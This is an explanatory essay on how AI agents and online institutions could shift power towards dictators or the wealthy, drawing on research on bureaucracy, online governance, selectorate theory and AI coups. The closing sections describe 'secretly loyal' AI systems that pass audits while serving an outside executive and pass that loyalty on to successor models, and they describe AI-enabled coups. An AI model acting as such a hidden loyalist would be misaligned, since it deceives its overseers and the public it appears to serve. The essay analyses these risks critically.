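# How AI and online institutions could favour rule by dictators or by the wealthy, and which checks could prevent it

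## The argument that online institutions concentrate power

People work, pay, claim benefits, vote and argue through institutions, which for most of the twentieth century relied on paper and staff. Since the 1960s, software has taken over more and more of their routine work. A digitised institution is an organisation whose records, dealings with people or decisions run through software. The latest development is the AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. AI agents can do some of the work that earlier software left to employees.

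Several writers see a political danger in this. A tax office or an army with thousands of members can act only if most of them go along, whereas a system of AI agents may need only somebody with the authority to instruct it. Automation would then move power from many employees to a few controllers, meaning the people or bodies able to change what a system does, decide whom it serves, or switch it off. The danger would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its controllers asked, because it comes from the controllers themselves.

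Earlier writers such as the sociologist Max Weber and the economist Friedrich Hayek worried that bureaucracy would spread power among masses of minor officials, each with enough leeway to spoil a stranger's life. Bovens and Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, recall this fear in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) and find that computers had largely removed the problem in some agencies. Officials at the counter had hardly any leeway left, while the people who designed the system had gained a good deal.

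### Three degrees of digitisation

An office can use software to keep its records while people do everything else. It can also deal with claimants through software, so that they apply and get their answers on a website. Or it can let the software decide. Bovens and Zouridis drew a similar scale, from "street-level" agencies, where officials handle every case in full, through "screen-level" ones, where the computer leads and people play a part, to "system-level" ones, where software handles routine cases without human involvement. Their scale does not match this one exactly, because it measures how much officials do in each case, not how claimants reach the office.

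Their main example was the Dutch student-grants office. Its officials once knew most of the applicants and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. They also used their own judgement, with mixed results. A girl could get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, to store data and print decisions. By the early 1980s officials in practice pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in such detail that staff only typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person looked at an application only if the student objected. From about 1996 students increasingly entered the data themselves, and the typists began to disappear too. The decision therefore moved into software roughly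 ten years before the dealings with students did, which shows that the degrees need not arrive in order.

Suppose the director of an office that pays housing support wants to refuse every claimant from a district that voted against the government, although the law gives no grounds for this.

When only its records are in software, the office employs 200 clerks. One clerk can refuse a claim, perhaps with a supervisor's signature, but any clerk may get a claim from the district, so the order works fully only if all 200 follow it. Later the office opens a portal that takes in and sorts applications, and 20 staff decide the cases. The director now needs the cooperation of those 20 and whoever maintains the portal. In the last version, AI agents read the documents, check incomes against tax records, decide the cases, write the letters and answer complaints. Two administrators can change the agents'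 instructions, so if one adds the order and the other approves it, the refusals can start the same evening.

Suppose each person, independently of the others, has a 5 per cent chance of refusing the order or telling a journalist about it. With 200 clerks, the chance that nobody does either is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. With 20 staff, not counting the portal's maintainers, it is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, and with two administrators it is 0.95², or 90 per cent. The 5 per cent is made up, and clerks in one building are hardly independent because they fear the same boss, so the calculation supports only the general point that an order is more likely to go unchallenged when fewer people handle it. The courts remain in all three versions. A Dutch administrative court, for instance, rejected the way the student-grants system had translated a travel-expenses rule into code.

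Government offices are at different points along this path. South Korea has moved dealings with citizens into AI on a large scale. Its AI Government24 assistant, which helps citizens find and apply for services, had 28.48 million cumulative users between March and June 2026, according to ministry figures in Cognizant's *AI and the future of public services under fiscal pressure* (2026). AI Magazine (2026) reports that Missouri's social services department uses AI as an assistant and leaves final decisions on eligibility to its caseworkers.

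The Swedish city of Trelleborg went further, and did so earlier. A caseworker meets each first-time applicant for financial aid, but people must reapply every month, and software can decide an online reapplication in less than a minute. The software compares income and expenses with the previous month's, draws on data from seven agencies, and passes the case to a person if circumstances have changed much. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation of welfare* (2020) reports that it handled about one in three reapplications in 2020. The city cut its benefits caseworkers from 11 to 3, according to the Eticas Foundation.

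Trelleborg's program follows fixed rules and contains nothing that a specialist would now call an AI agent. This fits Bovens and Zouridis's expectation that automation would suit laws with an if/then structure and large offices with many similar cases, but would suit laws that ask an official to weigh competing interests much less. AI agents matter because they might handle the irregular cases that rule-based software passes to an official. Vendors already market designs for the whole process. Microsoft's *Improve benefits eligibility determination and distribution with AI automations* covers everything from the application form to the payment, though the company describes the AI's role in decisions as support.

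### Kinds of rule, and two faults in a leader

Rule is dictatorial when the governed cannot remove or overrule the person or small group in charge. It is plutocratic when influence over decisions is proportional to wealth or ownership. It is democratic when the governed can remove and overrule their rulers and have an equal say in doing so.

These words apply to organisations as well as to states, and one organisation can mix them. In an ordinary company, shareholders have votes in proportion to their shares, which is plutocratic, while employees cannot dismiss the chief executive, which is dictatorial from their point of view. Plutocratic influence can also develop within a democracy. *Liberty by Design* (2025), a short book by the programmer Jordan Fisher on governing a society that runs on machines, gives the example of John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil. The company controlled 90 per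 cent of American oil refining and had so much influence over Pennsylvania's lawmakers that people mocked them as its legislature.

AI researchers call a system aligned when its aims match those of the people it should serve, and Fisher applies the word to political leaders too. A misaligned leader has aims that differ from the interests of the people they should serve. An unaccountable leader, well-meaning or not, does not have to answer to anyone who can sanction or remove them. The two are easy to confuse because the notorious leaders were both misaligned and unaccountable.

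The housing office shows the difference between alignment and accountability. A director who wants to withhold support from a hostile district, but whom the city council can dismiss at any time, is misaligned and accountable. Suppose her replacement sincerely wants every eligible household to get its money, but nobody has the power to inspect his work or dismiss him. He is aligned and unaccountable. If his tax data are wrong for seasonal workers, he may refuse several thousand families in good faith, and none of them can make him reconsider. When he retires, his successor will inherit the same unchecked control.

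### The argument in six premises

Fisher assumes that researchers will solve the technical problem of making AI systems do what their users want, though he acknowledges that this is optimistic. He then asks who those users will be. The premises of his argument are as follows.

1. Daily life and administration move into software. Fisher expects this whatever the intentions of those in office. Voters want cheaper government, companies have to keep up with their competitors, and no intelligence service wants to face an automated rival with human analysts alone.

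2. AI does the work of the staff behind the software. Large undertakings used to need large workforces, and somebody had to persuade those workers that the undertaking was at least tolerable. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a parallel statement of the argument from an organisation that gives careers advice, has two examples of scale: the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million.

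3. Software obeys its controllers where staff sometimes refused, as 12 of 16 social workers did when they left their jobs in the Swedish town of Kungsbacka over its adoption of Trelleborg's model. Fisher does not claim that an AI system must obey. In a short story inside *Liberty by Design* a general complains that an AI keeps rejecting orders as unethical, and the few people with access to its training remove the scruples. On this account an AI's refusals last for as long as its controllers put up with them.

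4. The controllers are few. Komaitis (2026), in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, contrasts AI with the early internet, where no single actor controlled who could publish and users could always leave. The leading AI systems depend on private data, specialised chips and scarce experts, which pulls control towards the centre. He grants that open-source models and models that people run on their own machines are exceptions, though he thinks them marginal. Fisher adds that some AI companies already restrict which of their own staff can use the newest systems, so that one person might end up with sole access and the others might not know.

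5. Some of the controllers will be misaligned. The premise does not require that most leaders be bad, or even many. Fisher wants institutions that would hold on the day voters elect a would-be tyrant, on the assumption that sooner or later they will.

6. Existing checks relied on human staff and human speed. Fisher lists thirty of what he calls implicit guardrails, among them the employee who resigns, the whistleblower, the policeman who lets something pass, and the difficulty of keeping a large conspiracy quiet. Constitutions and laws, he argues, took shape alongside these habits and lean on them. Slowness is on the list too. If AI made society change ten times as fast, a four-year presidential term would hold as much change as forty years do now, with no election in between.

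Fisher concludes that automation leads to tyranny by default unless governments first build new checks, chiefly by giving legislatures and courts their own AI. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world but accepts that society may adjust without special effort, for instance if competition keeps good AI cheap and widely available, or if AI makes direct democracy practical.

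Even without the premise about misaligned controllers, the argument leads to dictatorial rule, because a few people whom nobody can remove or overrule are a dictatorship however kind they are. The misalignment premise is needed to conclude that they would deliberately abuse their power. Whether the result is dictatorial or plutocratic depends on how the controllers gained control. A president or a general holds it through an office, the owner of an AI company through property, and the two may bargain with each other. 80,000 Hours makes a similar distinction between three routes: using AI to seize institutions outright, holding enough wealth to sway or bypass a government, and damaging the public's ability to understand events and act together.

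Fisher also has to explain why leaders would want this, since dictators today tend to rule poor countries. He observes that able people flee or stop trying, and that a rich American lives better than Kim Jong Un. Full automation would remove that penalty, because an economy that needs no human workers loses nothing when people stop trying. A single owner could take more from it than from any free society. Fisher thinks rivalry between states also encourages centralised power. A dictatorship can devote all its computing power and electricity to weapons research, while a democracy spreads its own across millions of private uses. The democracy eventually feels compelled to centralise in self-defence, a step even a well-meaning leader could take.

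### What is observation and what is forecast

Only part of this argument describes the present. Administration has already moved into software, and only a small group can alter any one system. There have been misaligned leaders throughout history, and it is safe to expect more. Rule-based programs already do as they are instructed. The Dutch system for traffic fines, which Bovens and Zouridis also studied, charged a fixed sum for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit whatever the circumstances. That AI agents will be as obedient is a forecast, since developers can train them to decline some instructions. The premise about checks combines a reading of history, that staff and slowness restrained leaders, with a prediction that nothing will replace them in time.

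Staff replacement on the scale Fisher has in mind is also a forecast, and specialists disagree widely about it. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but when asked about all human occupations, they gave 2116 as the date for the same odds. The two questions sound almost alike, which suggests that neither date should carry much weight.

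By late 2026 many organisations used AI agents, but few were run by them. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its small-business programme that August and found that 86 per cent used AI but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a US Chamber of Commerce Foundation survey in which 6 per cent of small-business workers who use AI use it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement. Adoption in government is similar. A vendor-sponsored survey in ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) found that 53 per cent of US federal technology executives were exploring or piloting agents and another 15 per cent were already using them. The federal tax agency uses agents to process requests,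 and the supplier says they will not pay out money or make final decisions. Fewer than a third of federal agencies have a documented procedure for switching an agent off, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall*. The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, launched four government agents in May 2026, including one for tax audits, and aims to run half of its government services and operations on agents within two years, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026).

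Evidence that AI has replaced staff is weaker. Researchers for the US National Bureau of Economic Research surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 90 per cent reported that AI had no effect on employment between 2023 and 2025, and on average the executives expected a fall of 0.7 per cent over the following three years, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). About 317,000 employees left the American federal government in 2025 and agencies hired about 68,000, according to IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?* (2026), which also describes a series of agreements that agencies signed with AI vendors that year. But many of those employees left through buyouts, early retirement and a deferred-resignation scheme during a deliberate downsizing, so the figures are not evidence that AI took over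 their work. Members of Congress suspected that AI had taken over some of it, and wrote to ask whether the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, was using AI to make decisions about benefits and replacing dismissed staff with chatbots. Their aides said the deadlines passed without a reply, according to The Star's *Trump's AI push raises red flags for poorest Americans* (2025).

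## How online spaces are governed by their owners or by wealth

AI agents run few institutions so far, but people have been joining online communities since the late 1970s. In most of these communities, a small group controls the software. Discussion groups, chat rooms and social networks therefore offer some evidence on whether life online already tends towards rule by dictators or the wealthy. It is weak evidence about governments, because losing a place in a chat group matters much less than losing housing support.

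### The powers of a founder

*Implicit Feudalism* (2021), an essay by the media scholar Nathan Schneider on the University of Colorado Boulder's website, compares a garden club whose president is his mother with a 500-person email group that he ran. The club has eight pages of bylaws, which members can consult when they fall out or have something to decide. Schneider tried to encourage democracy in the online communities he administered and found it very hard. The software had no function for holding elections or settling disputes. He could have organised a vote by hand, but the administrators would still have decided whether to act on the result.

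Schneider (2022), in *Admins, mods, and benevolent dictators for life*, argues that administrators normally rule their online communities absolutely, usually under rules set by a platform company, and that competition between communities is the main thing that keeps standards up. He calls this pattern "implicit feudalism". "Feudalism" is a metaphor for many small rulers under a large one, and "implicit" means that the platforms do not advertise the arrangement and often claim to be participatory.

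When a woman starts a group on a typical site, the software makes her its administrator. She can write the rules, delete posts, expel members, appoint other administrators, and choose her successor when she retires. Members can post, comment, like one another's posts, and leave. They cannot dismiss her, and they can appeal only to the company that owns the site.

The company has the same kind of power over her. Wael Ghonim, a Google employee, ran the Facebook page "We Are All Khaled Said", which helped set off the Arab Spring protests of 2011. Facebook took the page down because Ghonim was not using his real name, and relented after well-connected people in Silicon Valley intervened, according to Schneider's *Governable Spaces*, a 2024 book on democracy in online communities.

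Founders once had a practical reason for holding so much power. Early bulletin boards usually ran on a computer in the owner's home, which other hobbyists reached by telephone. The owner might be legally liable for what users posted, and could switch the computer off at any time. But a Facebook group runs on the company's computers, not its founder's, and since 1996 American law has protected platforms from most liability for what their users do.

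According to Schneider, the powers survived because they became a reward for moderating. America Online, an early commercial service, gave its volunteer moderators cheaper access until some of them protested and the Department of Labor began to ask whether this was underpaid work. Later platforms avoided such arrangements and offered moderators unchecked power instead. The technology did not require unchecked power, since one network of bulletin boards had a program for counting ballots, and the members of another, OneNet, voted its founder out.

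### When members can leave

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a badly run organisation: exit, which means leaving it, and voice, which means trying to change it from within. Defenders of the founder's powers can argue that exit limits those powers. A member who dislikes one group can join or start another, so a founder who wants members has to treat them well. This is often true of small groups, whose founders are easy to ignore. Schneider cites a study of servers for the game Minecraft, which players host much as hobbyists hosted bulletin boards. The median server lasted eight weeks, and more than half of the administrators never attracted a committed member.

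Exit is a weaker check on a group's owner when people value the group for who else is in it, which economists call a network effect. Imagine a local group with 2,000 members, each of whom values it at one cent a month for every other member, or about $20 a month in total. The owner starts deleting posts that criticise his shop, which bothers each member as much as losing $5 a month would. Somebody opens an identical group without the censorship. The first person to move would lose about $20 a month in value to avoid a $5 loss, so everybody stays, even though each member would be $5 a month better off if they all moved at once.

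If nobody can belong to both groups, moving becomes worthwhile only after 750 people have left. The new group is then worth $7.50 to a member, and the old one, with 1,250 people remaining, is worth $12.50 minus the $5 nuisance. The worse the owner behaves, the fewer people have to move together, and with a $19 nuisance about 50 would be enough. But as long as each member decides alone, the owner can make the group almost $20 a month worse than the alternative without losing anyone. Schneider gives the example of a chat network where quilters will always drift to the channel called #quilters, whatever its moderators are like.

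The ability to leave therefore restrains an owner when members can move together or take what they came for with them, as programmers can with freely available source code. It restrains the owner of a large social network much less, and members who leave one may lose customers or contact with relatives.

Social media give users plenty of room to complain, but Schneider and his co-author Seth Frey call most of this affective voice: people can express themselves and find others who agree, while somebody else decides whether anything changes. Effective voice produces a binding result through a transparent procedure, such as a vote that removes an administrator. By this standard, members of the garden club have more voice than members of most online groups with a thousand times as many messages.

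### Facebook's user votes

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook let its users vote on changes to the site's policies. The result would bind the company if 30 per cent of all users took part.

In April 2009 Facebook users voted on whether to keep the existing policy documents or adopt new ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported that only about 640,000 people, or 0.32 per cent of roughly 200 million users, had voted, and that about three-quarters of them preferred the new documents. Facebook said it would ignore its turnout threshold this time and accept the result. Turnout was lower in June 2012, when 342,632 people voted, or 0.038 per cent of users, according to The Daily Dot.

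Facebook's last user vote came that December, triggered by more than 20,000 comments on a proposal that would, among other changes, end the votes themselves (*Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy*, 2012). Of the 668,872 people who voted, 589,141 wanted to keep the existing policies, according to the audited result Schrage (2012) gave for the company in *Our Site Governance Vote*. That was 88 per cent of voters but less than 0.07 per cent of users. DW's *Facebook in the firing line* estimates that a binding result would have needed around 300 million voters. Facebook treated the vote as advice and brought in the new policies, ending the votes, on the day it published the final figures, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*.

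Facebook had a reasonable case against being bound by so few people, since a small organised group could have made rules for a billion others. It had emailed its users and put notices in their news feeds, but most still did not vote. However, the threshold, a turnout of 30 per cent of users, was also close to impossible to meet. About as many people voted in December 2012 as in 2009, but the number needed had risen from 60 million to 300 million because the site had grown. Facebook had set the threshold itself, and waived it in 2009, when voters agreed with the company. In December 2012 users had a formal say over whether to keep the voting rule, but Facebook applied the threshold and abolished the votes against the wishes of most people who took part. Schneider calls this "democracy theatre". His book does not separate the two votes, and the label fits the second much better than the first,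 whose result counted.

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he promised to abide by polls of users on company policy, although employees warned him that the polls were insecure and open to manipulation.

### Moderators on strike

Moderators can put pressure on a site's owners in a way that ordinary users can't, because the site depends on their unpaid work. Reddit consists of thousands of discussion groups called subreddits, each run by volunteers. In 2015 many moderators made their subreddits private at the same time, which blacked out much of the site, and the interim chief executive, Ellen Pao, resigned. This was an unusual success for user protest, but Schneider notes that Reddit afterwards enforced its site-wide policies more strictly, and moderators' own rules came to resemble the company's. Moderators closed their subreddits again in 2023 to protest Reddit's planned charges for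 outside apps to access its data, and this time the company did not give way.

In a strike of this kind, moderators close their subreddits and stop moderating. The closure is the weaker threat, because Reddit runs the servers and can reopen the subreddits. It would find it harder to replace thousands of people who read abusive posts without pay. Reddit already offers moderators a programmable tool, AutoModerator, that does some of the routine work. If an AI system could do nearly all the moderation, the company could reopen a subreddit and keep it tolerable without the strikers. It would also have less reason to reward volunteers with power. Users, even those who had never much liked their moderators, would then lose the one group on the site with some ability to resist its owners.

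AI could also help the strikers. A rival site needs moderation from its first day, and software that did this work would let five people open one instead of fifty. Leaving would be easier, but the software would not bring over the other members or the years of discussions, so the company would probably gain more from AI moderation than its moderators would.

### Shares with extra votes

The companies that own online spaces are often controlled by their founders. In an ordinary company, each share carries one vote, but many technology companies have dual-class shares, where the founder's shares carry more votes than the ones the public can buy.

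A founder who owns 10 million of a company's 100 million shares owns 10 per cent of the company. If her shares carry ten votes each and all the others carry one, she has 100 million votes against 90 million, or 52.6 per cent of the total. In general, a founder whose shares carry *k* votes each needs to own just over 1/(*k* + 1) of the company to outvote everyone else, which is about 9.1 per cent for ten votes. If the founder in this example made a bad decision, nobody else could stop it, and she would bear about a tenth of the loss.

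When Facebook first sold shares to the public in 2012, some of its shares carried more votes than others, which left Mark Zuckerberg with majority control. *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), by the legal scholar Julie Cohen, traces how the purpose of this structure changed. Lawyers first developed it for closely held firms, such as publishers, that wanted to raise money on the stock market. Companies used it in the 1980s to fend off hostile takeovers, and around 2000 technology start-ups adopted it to keep their founders in charge. Palantir, a data-analysis company, went further by giving its three founders a special class of stock that guarantees them 49.99 per cent of the votes.

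Cohen's larger subject is oligarchy. She follows the political scientist Jeffrey Winters in defining oligarchs as people who command enormous material resources and can use them to defend their wealth and position. Unlike capitalists, who use wealth to make money and affect politics as a side effect, oligarchs use it for political ends, with economic effects. AI companies' spending on elections can be an example. Cohen thinks Winters's categories need an addition for the founders of large platforms, because they control both a fortune and the systems through which other people communicate and trade. Founders who wanted a bigger company once had to accept more accountability to its investors, but dual-class shares now let them avoid this, so one person makes the company's choices. She says the other shareholders know they are powerless but are generally content with the profits.

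Dual-class shares fit dictatorial rule better than rule by the wealthy, though they are sometimes an example of the latter. The investors who own 90 per cent of the company in the example are wealthy too, but they cannot remove the founder. They can only sell their shares, much as members of an online group can leave but have no say in how it is run. Users can neither leave nor have a say if Cohen is right that these platforms have become too basic to everyday life to avoid.

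The dual-class share structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of power. Cohen points out that Amazon's founder kept control without it, that Apple's founders had sold down their stakes before the company went public, and that many high-technology ventures fail whoever controls them. OpenAI is a different kind of exception because an independent board controls it.

### Votes that people can buy

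Blockchain organisations come closer to pure plutocracy. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single server's owner can rewrite it. Groups that use blockchains to run funds and software projects are often called decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. They issue tokens that anyone can buy, and the holders vote on rules and spending, commonly with one vote per token. Schneider sees an opportunity in this, because founders no longer hold absolute power simply by owning the server. But he also calls much of this world "unabashedly plutocratic". Plurality's *A Widening Gulf*, which argues that technology and democracy can be allies, also says that blockchains have strengthened financial capitalism.

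Suppose an organisation gives its 1,000 members one vote per token. Ten members hold 14,400 tokens each, and the other 990 hold 100 each. The ten have 144,000 of the 243,000 votes, or 59 per cent, so they win every vote if they agree. They could vote to pay the whole treasury to a firm they own, unless the organisation's rules or a court prevented it. Holdings in real organisations may be more or less equal than this, but the voting rule doesn't limit how unequal they become, because members can buy more votes.

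Quadratic voting is meant to weaken the link between wealth and votes. Voters buy votes on a question with credits, and *n* votes cost *n*² credits, so one vote costs one credit, two cost four and three cost nine. People who care strongly can cast several votes, but each extra vote costs more than the last. In the basic scheme, everybody gets the same number of credits. Suppose an organisation counts tokens as credits instead, and ten members hold 14,400 tokens each while the other 990 hold 100 each. The ten richest could then cast 120 votes each on a question and the others ten each. That would give the richest 1,200 votes against 9,900, or about 11 per cent of the total.

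This works only if each person has one account. On most blockchains, anyone can open as many as they like without giving a name. A large holder can divide her 14,400 tokens among 144 accounts with 100 tokens each. Each account gets ten votes, so she now has 1,440 instead of 120. If all ten large holders do this, they have 14,400 votes against 9,900, which is the same 59 per cent they would have under one vote per token. If they put every token in its own account, they have 144,000 votes, or 94 per cent of the total. The small holders could split their tokens in the same way, but that would only bring the large holders back down to the 59 per cent the scheme was meant to prevent.

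Identity checks can limit each person to one registration, but whoever runs the register becomes a new controller, because they can refuse to enter people in it. Even a perfect register would not stop a rich member from paying other people to vote with her tokens.

### Wikipedia and Debian

Some large online projects have escaped both forms of rule. The developers of Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, elect a project leader under a written constitution. Wikipedia's volunteers elect administrators, who have special powers on the site. Jimmy Wales, a founder of Wikipedia, also has a special role and likes to describe himself as a constitutional monarch, but his powers have shrunk after he overstepped them several times.

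Wikipedia's editors built their democracy on top of its software, in policies and procedures that they wrote on the same kind of pages as the encyclopedia. The software, MediaWiki, is available to anyone, and by default it gives all privileges to whoever installs it. Schneider cites a study of 683 other wikis that used MediaWiki on a commercial platform, most of which tended towards oligarchy, so the software does not explain Wikipedia's success. This is good evidence that groups can overcome the default, but that few bother to.

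Debian's admission process probably matters as much as its elections. Newcomers have to show their skill in a detailed procedure before they become members, so the voters know the project and have already put work into it. Facebook, by contrast, asked a billion people to vote on legal documents that few of them had read. Debian's procedure also makes it hard for one person to pose as several voters. The drawback is that people who only use Debian have no vote.

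Both projects belong to non-profit organisations, so no investor gains from overruling the members. Non-profit ownership cannot be the whole explanation, because Linux also has a non-profit foundation, and its founder, Linus Torvalds, still has the final say over what goes into it. User ownership is not enough either. The River, a user-owned cooperative founded by former members of an early online community called The WELL, never flourished.

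Free software also has the advantage of credible exit. Anyone may copy Debian's code and build something else with it, as the company behind Ubuntu did. Ubuntu's founder uses the online name "sabdfl", short for self-appointed benevolent dictator for life. Because developers can take the code with them when they leave, Debian's leaders have more to fear from unhappy developers than the owner of a social network has from unhappy users.

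The community that develops the programming language Python moved from rule by its founder to rule by an elected council. Guido van Rossum, who created the language, led the community for almost thirty years and resigned abruptly in 2018. The developers considered everything from a new dictator to no structure at all, and chose an elected council of five. The change was orderly because they already had a procedure they trusted for proposing and adopting changes to the language. A group that has no such procedure when its founder leaves is in a worse position.

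These projects show that democratic rule can work on a large scale online if members care about the result and the owner does not profit from ignoring them. But none of them is a model for everything online. Wikipedia's governance has become less open over time, according to research Schneider cites, and he accepts that a single leader may suit a community in its early days.

### Whether online habits affect politics

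Schneider also claims that life under administrators makes people more tolerant of autocratic chief executives and authoritarian politicians. If so, online communities matter to the argument about AI, even though their own decisions are minor, because they weaken the habits that democracies need. An earlier abstract of *Admins, Mods, and Benevolent Dictators for Life* made the more cautious claim that users "may be learning to trust effective absolutism".

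An earlier version of this idea comes from Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and thought that Americans learned to govern themselves by running clubs and associations. Schneider cites modern research, including a study by Wu and Paluck on participation at work, which finds that people who take part in local democratic activities are more likely to get involved in government. This supports half of Schneider's claim. If practice builds democratic habits, people who swap a garden club for a Facebook group may lose some of that practice. The research does not support the other half, that the Facebook group teaches them to like autocrats.

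The rest of Schneider's evidence is mostly about timing. Online networks spread shortly before a new generation of authoritarian leaders rose, and by one count the share of the world's population living in autocracies went from 49 to 70 per cent between 2011 and 2021. But Schneider lists other possible causes, including inequality, migration and corruption, and social media could have helped these leaders through propaganda or polarisation without changing people's views of administrators.

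Some of Schneider's own evidence counts against the idea that users are learning to trust absolute rule. The Occupy Wall Street protesters of 2011 organised through social media and then made their decisions in assemblies that aimed at consensus. He also reports that users have a low opinion of moderation on the largest platforms, and he concedes that democracies have long coexisted with workplaces and families in which one person gave the orders.

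Schneider calls much of what he argues for "untested supposition", and that description also fits his claim about politicians. Researchers could test the claim by setting up several hundred new online groups and letting members elect the administrators in a randomly chosen half. A year later, they could ask the members of all the groups whether a president should obey a court that rules against him.

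## Why rulers need many people, and what AI workers change

A president who wants to defy a court needs other people to go along with it. Treasury staff have to keep paying for a policy that the judges have struck down, and police officers have to not intervene. The argument about AI rests on the assumption that people in these jobs sometimes refuse and that software would not. Political scientists have a theory of why these people matter to rulers, and there is some evidence of how they behave from one night in Seoul and a series of experiments.

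### The people a ruler cannot do without

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that all leaders want to stay in office. The selectorate, S, is everyone who helps choose the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Under universal suffrage, S is the electorate and W is about half of those who vote, or fewer under some electoral systems. In a one-party state, S might be several million party members and W a few hundred generals and officials.

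A leader can win support with public goods, such as clean water or honest courts, which benefit everybody, or with private rewards, such as cash or import licences, which go only to the coalition. Private rewards are a poor way to win the support of a large coalition, because each member's share is small.

In a hypothetical small state with a budget of 100 and a selectorate of 1,000, the ruler can spend everything on public goods, which gives each person a benefit worth 0.5. Or he can divide the budget equally among the members of his coalition and give everybody else nothing. In a coalition of 400, each member's share would be 0.25, so the members prefer public goods and the ruler builds clinics. In a coalition of 40, the share would be 2.5, so they prefer the money. The two options are worth the same to members when the coalition has 200 people. Real rulers do some of both, because the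 first clinic is worth far more than the hundredth, but a larger coalition still shifts spending towards public goods.

Suppose the ruler with the coalition of 400 replaces its 380 officers and officials with AI systems that follow his orders. He then depends only on the other 20, his ministers and generals. He can give each of them 5 in private rewards instead of 0.5 in public goods, so he closes the clinics. The selectorate's total benefits fall from 500 to 100.

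The ruler may not have to hand over the whole 100. A supporter who switches to a rival risks being dropped once the rival is in power. If the rival picked his lasting coalition at random from the selectorate, the supporter's chance of a place would be W/S, which is 40 per cent for a coalition of 400 but 2 per cent for a coalition of 20. Members of a small coalition therefore have more to lose by defecting and will accept less to stay, and the ruler keeps the difference.

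The theory is hard to test, because countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies and differ from dictatorships in many other ways. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone disputed the original statistics on these grounds in 2008, and Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors replied with new tests. The example above also simplifies by treating all 400 supporters as indispensable, whereas a real ruler can lose a few clerks, or even a few colonels, as long as enough of the others cooperate.

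AI officials would change how many people an elected leader needs to cancel an election, but not how many votes it takes to win one.

### States that depend on their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this argument. It argues that states serve people tolerably well largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that elections are only the most visible part of this arrangement. Even a totalitarian government has to staff its security forces, so it cannot treat soldiers' families too badly. An angry army may overthrow the government or let someone else do so, and individual soldiers can refuse orders. The need for educated workers can also have political effects. The paper cites South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies that invested in schooling and the rule of law, and became democracies two generations later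 partly as a result.

On this account, nobody has to plan a seizure of power. Each ministry automates because AI is cheaper or because rival states are doing it. Rulers also have reason to like AI officials, which would not take bribes or build their own power base. Elections might continue as before while the government has less and less to lose by ignoring voters.

A state's dependence on people doesn't fully explain how it treats them. Slave-owning societies depended heavily on slaves' labour but gave them no rights, because slaves had almost no way to withhold their work collectively. Democracies support many pensioners who will never work or fight again, because their votes give them influence over the government. But that influence still depends on officials and soldiers accepting election results.

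### AI workers with one master

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about what a leader might do on purpose, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a drift. The paper concerns future AI that surpasses human experts in fields such as strategy, administration and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. A ruler today has to earn and keep the loyalty of his staff. AI workers could be "singularly loyal", meaning they would serve one person or a small group whatever the law required. A ruler with such workers could later replace even the allies who had helped him to power, so in selectorate theory's terms, W would shrink towards one.

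Davidson and colleagues expect pressure to make AI follow the law, especially in an army, so they don't expect developers to build slavishly loyal systems by default. But they worry about cases where nobody settles what the law requires. In one of their scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival is arming, and the head of state insists that they obey their commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without saying which comes first, and nobody would notice the gap in quiet times.

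In *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) apply the same reasoning to American civil servants. A president's orders often have little effect until public employees change what they do, and most career officials outlast the president. They compare this steadying effect to ballast. If AI did the work, changing a single instruction could redirect a whole federal welfare programme, as in the housing office, or steer a regulator away from a favoured company.

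Relying on many officials slows good governments as well as bad ones, and Schneier and Sanders accept that AI could let new leaders carry out voters' wishes sooner. AI could also make a bad government's changes easier to reverse. Replacing loyalists throughout the ministries takes a successor years, while restoring an AI system's old instructions might take an evening. This helps only if the first government lets a successor take office.

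Davidson and colleagues also worry about secretly loyal AI systems, which would appear to serve their institution while working for somebody else. They think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company. Once AI systems did most of the work to build their successors, few employees would be able to notice what that executive had asked for, and each generation of systems could pass the loyalty on to the next. A ministry might then buy a system that passed all its tests but secretly followed instructions from outside the government. If a president replaced his officials with that system, the benefit would go to whoever it secretly served.

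This is the more speculative part of their case. They concede that researchers can today train only basic, easily discovered deception into AI, and that detection methods will also improve. But they fear that auditors will fall behind because the company being audited has better AI.

### Seoul, 3 December 2024

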